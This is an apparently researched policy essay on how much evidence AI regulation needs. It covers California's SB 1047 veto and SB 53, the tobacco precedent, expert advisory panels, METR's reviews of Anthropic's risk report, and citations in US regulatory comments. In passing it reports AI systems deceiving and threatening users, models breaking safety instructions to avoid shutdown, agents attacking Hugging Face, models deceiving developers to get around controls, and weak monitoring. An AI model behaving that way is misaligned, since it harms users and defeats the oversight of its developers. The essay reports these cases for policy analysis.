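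The governor did not say what result would have been enough. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis, and complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. That complaint is a little unfair, since a badly aimed rule can do both. Whether the bill had enough empirical support is harder to judge, because without a stated threshold nobody can show that it met the demand for evidence or failed it.

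### Who produces the evidence, and what nobody studies

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence should guide policy, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on it will systematically neglect some risks.

Much of the bias comes from the companies. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate their products' dangers too closely. Lawyers commonly advise them against putting such dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may read the document to a jury.

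Industry has a strong presence in academic research too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 essay did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. The essay's website later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not identify those affiliations. A legislator reading the essay would have wanted to know about these ties, even though they don't make its argument wrong.

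Other gaps in the evidence would exist even if every company were candid, because researchers study what they can measure. They can easily count the openly racist statements a model makes and train it to stop, but the model may still associate different groups with different qualities in ways that are much harder to detect. Researchers have also found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether models are harmless mostly reflect how capable the models are in general.

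A good safety record can mislead when a harm has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes led engineers to neglect warnings. In fact, the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. One of the engineers later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. The evidence was the same under either rule, so the decision depended on whether the engineers had to prove the launch safe or unsafe.

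### The tobacco precedent

Casper and colleagues also argue that an industry facing regulation gains from every year of delay, and that asking for more research is a respectable way to delay. The standard example is tobacco, which Bommasani and colleagues describe more fully. Good evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That year cigarette makers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. They also supported organisations that kept calling for further studies, and one executive explained that "doubt is our product".

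The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, and lawsuits eventually revealed what they had known. In 1998 the four largest firms settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

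Casper and colleagues show the resemblance by printing three quotations without names and inviting readers to guess the speakers. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and her colleagues. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this is weak evidence about anyone's motives, because honest and dishonest people ask for proof in the same words.

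The tobacco companies hid evidence that cigarettes were harmful. Judged honestly, everything they knew would have met even a high standard of proof long before 1964. The precedent is therefore a much better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for acting on less proof. It also fits AI imperfectly. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, and some commenters on their draft thought AI companies were far more forthcoming. Several developers publish warnings about their own products, but they can still withhold the records that would let outsiders check those warnings.

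### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels provide that information.

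They list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute. They consider the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would fill in forms needlessly. Some of the other measures have larger downsides. Independent risk assessments cost far more than filling in a form, and few people are qualified to do them. Requiring companies to report the dangers they find also gives them a reason to find fewer, unless the law requires them to look.

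The California Report takes a similar position, though it came from the other side of the dispute. On the day of the veto, Newsom said he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on the trajectory analysis he wanted (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li and Bommasani had signed the 2024 essay. Their group's final report, in June 2025, recommended "trust but verify".

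Bommasani and colleagues first widen what counts as evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy often means randomised trials, but economic policy has long relied on forecasts, and the science of testing AI is too young for the medical standard. They would accept simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. This is a concession to critics of a high standard, because it allows evidence about harms that have not yet happened.

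They then propose ways to get more evidence, the simplest of which is disclosure. A 2024 index scored leading developers on how much they tell the public. The average score was 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Companies already produce much of this information internally, so publishing it should be fairly cheap.

Disclosure reveals only what a company has found, so the report also recommends protecting outside researchers. Many developers' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, and researchers who do it anyway risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Computer security researchers already have similar protection.

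The third source is a system for reporting harm after release, like those for aircraft and vaccines. Bommasani and colleagues would make reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They would start with a short list of reportable events, because too many trivial reports can hide the serious ones. They concede that people under-report even when the law requires them to report, as happens with vaccine reactions.

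Such rules still don't settle the standard of proof. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular law and do not say what finding should trigger a substantive one. Governments also can't just wait for scientists to agree. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no established process for AI researchers to reach a consensus on policy. Without a trigger agreed in advance, each new piece of evidence can restart the argument over whether to act.

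### What California adopted

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the California Report and as much narrower than SB 1047.

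California's SB 53, as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), places its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. Penalties go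 up to $1 million per violation.

Newsom had objected to selecting models by size and cost, yet he signed SB 53, which selects them by computing power and the developer's revenue. The obligations had changed much more than the threshold. SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do, and sets no particular safety standard. Newsom may have required less proof because the law committed the state to less. Ordinary lobbying could also explain the outcome, since the committee says the legislature narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

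The legislature cut some provisions that would have produced evidence, including independent audits from 2030 and whistleblower protections for contractors. The final law also contains no safe harbour for outside researchers. It counts losing control of a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Under that rule alone, OpenAI would not have to report to California most of the losses of control it acknowledged, unless people were physically hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face met those conditions.

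Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state does not have to start publishing annual anonymised totals until 2027. The public has therefore yet to see much of the evidence the law was meant to generate.

### Acting now or waiting: an illustration

A calculation with invented figures helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and, if taken now, would prevent 40% of a harm that would otherwise cost $500 billion. If the harm is coming, acting now saves $200 billion, so acting now is better than never acting once the probability of the harm exceeds 0.5%. At a probability of 1%, acting now saves $2 billion on average, for a net gain of $1 billion.

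Suppose the government could instead wait a year for a perfect test. It would pay for the precaution only if the danger proved real, which has a 1% chance. If it could still prevent 40% of the harm, the average gain would be 1% of $199 billion, or $1.99 billion, nearly twice the gain from acting now. If it could prevent only 10% after the wait, the average gain would be 1% of $49 billion, or $0.49 billion, about half the gain from acting now. The two choices are equally good if the government could still prevent about 20% of the harm after waiting.

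Two variations make the example more like real policy. In the first, the test detects 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. In the second, the government acts now but spreads the $1 billion evenly over ten years, and repeals the rule after the first year if a perfect test finds no danger.

| Choice, at a 1% probability of harm | Average gain if 40% stays preventable | Average gain if waiting cuts this to 10% |
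|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 |
| Act now and pay in full | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | $1.99 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Wait a year for the fallible test | $1.49 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Act now, repeal if a perfect test finds no danger | $1.89 billion | $1.89 billion |

The dispute depends on how fast the chance to prevent harm shrinks and how much governments would learn by waiting. Someone who expects AI capabilities to jump and companies to withhold their test results will think governments would lose a lot and learn little by waiting. Someone who expects steady progress and improving science will think the opposite. They could agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about the law. The probability also matters. If it is 5% rather than 1%, waiting for even a perfect test is worthwhile only if the preventable share stays above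 about 36%.

The repealable rule does well in both columns, which suggests that lock-in deserves more attention than it usually gets. Governments would need much less proof to adopt a rule if they could reliably withdraw it when it turned out to be bad. They often can't, because officials and companies get used to a rule and some come to depend on it. An expiry date in the law helps because keeping the rule then requires a new vote. Rules that produce evidence also help, by improving the test.

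### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows the real probability of an AI catastrophe because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, there is no record of past ones from which to calculate it. But a legislator who refuses to name a number still has to vote, and in the example a vote against the precaution makes sense only if the probability is below 0.5% or waiting is better. The other inputs are also uncertain. If the precaution prevented 4% of the harm instead of 40%, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%, so people who are confident that AI is dangerous also need evidence that their remedy works, which they sometimes forget.

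The calculation also fails if the loss is infinite, as some people consider human extinction to be. Any probability of extinction above zero would then justify any sacrifice to reduce it. The calculation would justify both halting AI in case it kills everyone and speeding it up in case it prevents a plague that would, so it could not help a government choose between them.

Finally, an average does not show who bears the cost and who suffers the harm. Developers and their customers would pay for most of a precaution, while the harm could fall on people who never used the product and live far from California. If the government delays for a year, the companies also keep the resulting profits. Treating a billion dollars of lost revenue as equal to a billion dollars of injury is a moral choice that the arithmetic cannot justify.

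### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has an older rule for acting when the probabilities are unknown, the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. For frontier AI that would come close to a ban, since no existing test can prove a model safe.

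The standard objection is that precautions carry risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. A rule that slows AI might delay medical discoveries or, as Newsom worried SB 1047 would, lead people to trust the models it doesn't cover. In the illustration, if the precaution also cost $1 billion in lost discoveries, the threshold would double to 1%, and acting at that probability would no longer bring a net gain.

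Sunstein's objection refutes the strong principle as a general rule, but it mostly doesn't apply to the Rio version, which already requires measures to be cost-effective. In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed limiting the strong principle to harms that could spread everywhere and from which there would be no recovery. This avoids paralysis in most cases because few technologies threaten such harm, but experts disagree about whether frontier AI is one of them.

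## Expert advisory bodies, how they reach findings and who sees them

Legislators can't themselves settle a disagreement among experts, so governments turn to expert advisory bodies. The main sources of this advice on frontier AI are the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel at the United Nations, another under the EU's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, asked why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They proposed three criteria. Credibility is whether the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. Salience is whether the advice bears on a decision somebody has to make. Legitimacy is whether the people affected think the process was fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values. Cash and colleagues found that efforts to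 raise one usually weaken the others. They studied environmental and development programmes, but the same tension appears in AI, where a government that helps to edit a report will accept it more readily but scientists may believe it less.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because so much changes in a year, the team also publishes shorter "key updates" between editions, starting with one on capabilities in October 2025.

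More than 30 people write the report under its chair, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then goes to the nominees of governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", and the governments' nominees give technical feedback but do not vote. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so its approval depends on his judgement.

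This resembles the British habit of trusting a respected chair, and the British government is heavily involved. It holds the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The best protection against the chair's bias is probably the choice of writers. They include Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took different sides over evidence-based AI policy, and Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of catastrophe. Where such people disagree, the report describes the range of views and the likely reasons, but it doesn't attach names or numbers to them. Readers learn that experts are divided over loss of control, but not whether the split is even or 90 to 10.

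The nominating countries include China, India, Kenya and Rwanda but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are. This absence weakens the report's legitimacy in the country where it would matter most. The second edition also covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. This makes it more useful to officials worried about cyberattacks, but less useful to those whose citizens mostly encounter AI in decisions such as loan refusals.

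### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, and the Secretary-General picked 40 of them for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. No country could have more than two members.

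When the list of panel members reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 or so member states did not vote, which does not necessarily mean they objected. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two of its members are American. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close ties to a state-owned bank. The panel had not yet made any findings whose credibility could be judged. These governments were judging only who had set it up and who sat on it, which are questions of legitimacy in Cash and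 colleagues' terms.

Governments had already disagreed over how much influence they should have on the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recounts the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to limit big technology companies' involvement, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. The governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would adopt its working methods.

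The panel produced its preliminary report in less than four months. Its members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They published the report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN staff helped with logistics and drafting but did not review or approve the findings.

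The panel's method for settling disagreements among its members is less clear. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. At the launch, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". These are different rules, because a single member could keep a finding out of the report only if every member had to agree to it.

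In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain that the panel has published no threshold for consensus and no method for handling minority views, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement. Britain's delegate had asked for such procedures in February. The report does list subjects on which the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. This list shows governments what nobody knows yet, but not where one group of experts holds a view that another group thinks is wrong.

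Governments should also be careful about treating the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report as two separate confirmations of the same warning. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report, and the panel cites that report when it explains the evidence dilemma. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than it seems.

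### The EU's panel and Britain's institute

The EU's scientific panel works much closer to enforcement. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a panel of up to 60 experts, with one to three from each member state, who serve renewable two-year terms. They started on 1 June 2026. The European Commission selects them, and the AI Act requires them to be independent of AI developers.

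Besides giving advice, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. The panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The panel may also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf.

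Suspicion is a much lower standard than scientific consensus, which is appropriate because an alert only starts an inquiry. The lower standard lets experts report early or contested signals. The drawback is secrecy, since the experts must keep companies' information confidential and alerts go to officials rather than the public. The panel is too new for anyone to say how well this works.

Britain's AI Security Institute has employees instead of appointed members. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it advises the government but has no regulatory powers. The international panels mostly synthesise other people's research, whereas the institute gathers first-hand evidence by testing models itself. Companies give it early access to models voluntarily, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. In May 2024 it published results for five models, several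 of which had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but it identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell who had made them. Later that year it named the models it had tested jointly with its American counterpart.

The institute's technical work gives it credibility with other governments, but its legitimacy abroad is limited because it answers to one country's ministers. Jointly running an international report partly avoids this problem, because the institute can contribute staff and money to a text that no British minister approves.

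### The climate panel as a model

Nearly everyone who designs an expert advisory body on AI compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Governments nominate its authors, agree the outline of each report and comment on drafts. Governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to keep it consistent with the underlying chapters. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

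Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result, because they can't easily disown a text that their own delegates approved. It also lets them remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014, delegates in Berlin cut a summary's charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts stayed in the full report. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, approval has become harder as climate policy has become more political.

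Like the IPCC, the AI panels aim to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", but they dropped the IPCC's practice of government approval. Bengio told reporters at the launch that people who had watched the wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart. Speed was another good reason to drop government approval. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 2,000-fold in six and a half years, so a report on an IPCC timetable would describe systems that nobody used any more.

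A government that hasn't approved the findings, though, can ignore them without going back on anything it agreed to. But the United States seems unlikely to have accepted a text from a panel it had voted against, so requiring every government's consent might have produced no report at all.

The promise not to prescribe has also proved hard to keep. The UN panel's report calls a UN-based forum for talks with AI developers "one promising option". Ressa said at the launch that the most urgent shift in governance was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. At least four of the ten journalists who asked questions that day pressed the co-chairs on recommendations or commitments. An Agence France-Presse reporter made the best case for them, pointing out that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked.

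Bengio answered that scientists, himself included, can campaign in their own names while the panel sticks to evidence. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts it. That division is reasonable, but an audience can't easily tell which role a scientist is speaking in, and a government that dislikes Bengio's campaigning may discount his panel.

### What a consensus rule leaves out

Ressa described the UN report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they work towards a middle position, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The National also reported that the panel required broad consensus before including a finding. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that the report's findings are not just one faction's view.

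An example with invented numbers shows how often a unanimity rule can block a true finding. Suppose a claim is true but contested, and each of 40 members independently has a 90% chance of accepting it. All 40 will accept it only about 1.5% of the time, whereas a two-thirds majority will almost always accept it. Now suppose the claim is false and each member has a 50% chance of accepting it. All 40 will almost never accept it, and a two-thirds majority will do so about 2% of the time. Real members talk to each other and compromise on wording, so the real gap is smaller, but a rule near unanimity still blocks many true findings to prevent a few false ones.

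This has happened in climate science. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Those figures left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. The report disclosed the omission, but readers remember a range much more easily than a caveat. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and gave a higher range, 26 to 82 centimetres by the end of the century. In 2021 the IPCC handled the problem better by giving a likely range and stating separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

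The UN panel's consensus rule let some alarming claims through. Its report states that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report gives too much space to catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, and they suspect that this reflects the research interests of some prominent members. Consensus can also remove reassuring claims, though Ressa's metaphor implies that what the panel left out was more frightening than what it kept. A member who expected AI progress to stall would have had just as much trouble getting that into the text.

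Before the UN's scientific panel on AI existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed printing notes of dissent and letting a two-thirds majority approve a report if consensus failed. Tucker and colleagues want competing positions set out side by side, with graded statements of confidence. The danger is that an interested party will quote the dissent and ignore the rest. Stating how many members dissent, and on what evidence, would make that harder. On balance, the panel would do better to print dissent, because governments facing a possible catastrophe need to know what a well-informed minority fears.

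The panel could not have debated the most important missing evidence under any voting rule. Its data ran to May, and OpenAI had not made public the warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in the weeks before the launch.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can sometimes see evidence that expert panels can't. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies let it use their models for free. In 2026 METR evaluated several of Anthropic's claims about the safety of its models.

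Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend). The estimate rose from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" estimate with a chain of eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

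The review appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

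Anthropic and METR gave July's models the same rating, but they gave governments quite different reasons to worry about next year's. Someone who heard only that they agreed would miss this difference. If the models are safe because they are weak, that reason for reassurance no longer holds once they improve, though it might last longer if they are safe because Anthropic trained them well.

Anthropic's public version left out examples that METR could read in the internal one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since describing gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. But a careful outsider who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

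Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. The veto is still a problem because the public never hears of a review that a company has blocked, so published reviews could be more favourable to companies than reviews overall.

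METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 5 November and covered the danger of AI taking over AI research. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had also faulted Anthropic's argument on this subject earlier in the year, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition. The reviewers did not think that edition adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

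METR released a companion analysis the same day, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani write that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the analysis. At the UN launch in July, Bengio had described AI speeding up AI research as one plausible scenario among several. Four months later, METR was able to measure the pace of improvement inside a leading company because Anthropic had given it access.

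METR's reviews are credible, and they are highly salient because they concern named models and a specific claim. They are weakest on legitimacy, because no government appointed METR, and Anthropic decided what METR could see.

### What outsiders can see

Jasanoff treats the visibility of expert bodies as one way political cultures differ. The AI bodies and the IPCC also differ a good deal in visibility.

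| Body | Who has the last word on the text | How disagreement appears | What outsiders can see of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The writers, with the chair ultimately responsible | As a range of views, without names or numbers | Names of writers, advisers and reviewers |
| UN panel | The 40 members | A statement of "broad consensus" and a list of evidence gaps | Members, donors and number of meetings |
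| EU scientific panel | The panel, for its own advice and alerts | Too new to judge | Members' declarations of interests, which the AI Act makes public |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, inside a government department | Seldom visible in its joint findings | Methods and selected test results |
| IPCC | Governments, for the summary; authors, for the chapters | Graded statements of confidence | Drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies, after publication |

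The UN requires its panel's members to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but it has not published their declarations. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' interests, while the IPCC collects declarations in confidence and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues argue for public declarations because the panel itself warns about the power of a few companies. They also point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave or on what conditions. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that first proposed the panel, and that the site that published the article has taken money from the Omidyar Network.

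Tucker and colleagues argue that readers have no way to check whether anyone has captured the panel, though they don't allege that anyone has. They make the same criticism of the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but according to Tucker and colleagues it relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

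Opening the meetings to the public would make experts less willing to change their minds. Publishing comments and replies afterwards, as the IPCC does, mostly avoids this problem. That approach would suit the International AI Safety Report particularly well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed its text about the dangers of their own products. Readers might want to know what changes the companies requested.

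### How well known the bodies are

Making an advisory body's procedures visible helps only people who have heard of the body. No one seems to have systematically measured how often the press covers these bodies, how often policy documents cite them, or how many members of the public know they exist.

Three of the UN report's 386 numbered references are to the International AI Safety Report series, and two of those are the same edition listed twice. The UN sent its report to all 193 member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the summary in six languages and the full text in English and French. The ten journalists who asked questions at the launch came from outlets including Reuters, Al Jazeera and the Economic Times of India, and none worked for an American newspaper or broadcaster. These figures show that the reports reached certain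 institutions, but not whether anyone there read them or acted on them.

Press coverage can also change a finding before it reaches the public. The National wrote that the UN report "urged governments to strengthen international co-operation", although both co-chairs had insisted at the launch that they were making no recommendations. The Next Web wrote that most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with the new misalignment rating, but that the more serious disclosure was that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months of contractors' chats. Counting headlines would therefore measure how well known a report was, but not which of its findings people had taken in.

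Better measures would not be hard to make. Researchers could count mentions in a fixed set of newspapers and search legislative records for the reports' titles. They could also ask a random sample of adults which bodies on a list they had heard of. The list would need to include an invented body, since some people will claim to recognise one that doesn't exist.

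## Which evidence reaches regulators and legislators

Expert panels report to governments, but in the United States anyone can send evidence to a federal agency. Before an agency makes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Agencies also issue requests for information before they have a proposal. The notices and comments go into a public file called a docket, so researchers can count what people submit, which they can't do for what people present in private meetings.

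In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments about AI to find out which kinds of organisation supply evidence and what kinds of evidence they supply.

### Counting citations

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, for terms such as "large language model" and "frontier model", and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI, and the agency had to have published something in response, such as guidance or a report. (One of their regression tables lists 26 dockets rather than 40.)

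These dockets received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of these short comments. The team also excluded unreadable files, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and every attachment after the first. Fewer than one comment in five remained. The sample is reasonable for studying citations but a poor guide to what ordinary people told the agencies. The dockets concern AI in general, so the results aren't specific to severe risks from frontier systems.

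A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted each citation and the sentence it supported. On comments that the researchers had marked by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the differences between groups unless the model did much worse on one group's comments than on another's. Just over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government resources and 6% to legal sources.

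Longer comments contain more citations, so the regression controls for length. It also accounts for the fact that some organisations comment repeatedly and some dockets attract more citations than others. A business comment of typical length, the baseline, has about four citations, and a university comment of the same length has nearly ten.

| Commenter, relative to business | All citations | Research | Government | Legal | Websites |
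|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* | 1.52* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* | 1.63* |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

An asterisk marks a difference from business that could easily be due to chance. The ratios for each type of source come from the paper's chart. The paper's text gives slightly different values for some, such as 7.84 instead of 8.16 for universities' use of research.

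Universities' lead is almost entirely in research articles. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.6), but even the low end is a big difference. Civil society groups cite more of every type of source. According to the abstract, universities and government bodies also make significantly more legal citations than business, but the chart doesn't support this.

Trade groups mostly represent companies, yet they cite legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their trade groups. If so, counting companies and trade groups separately makes industry's case look less well documented than it is.

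### Information capture

Regulatory capture happens when the firms an agency regulates shape its rules for their own benefit. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a version she called information capture, in which firms gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. An agency has to work through all of it, and groups with less money can't keep up. This seems likely to happen with AI, because agencies depend on technical knowledge that developers are the most likely to have.

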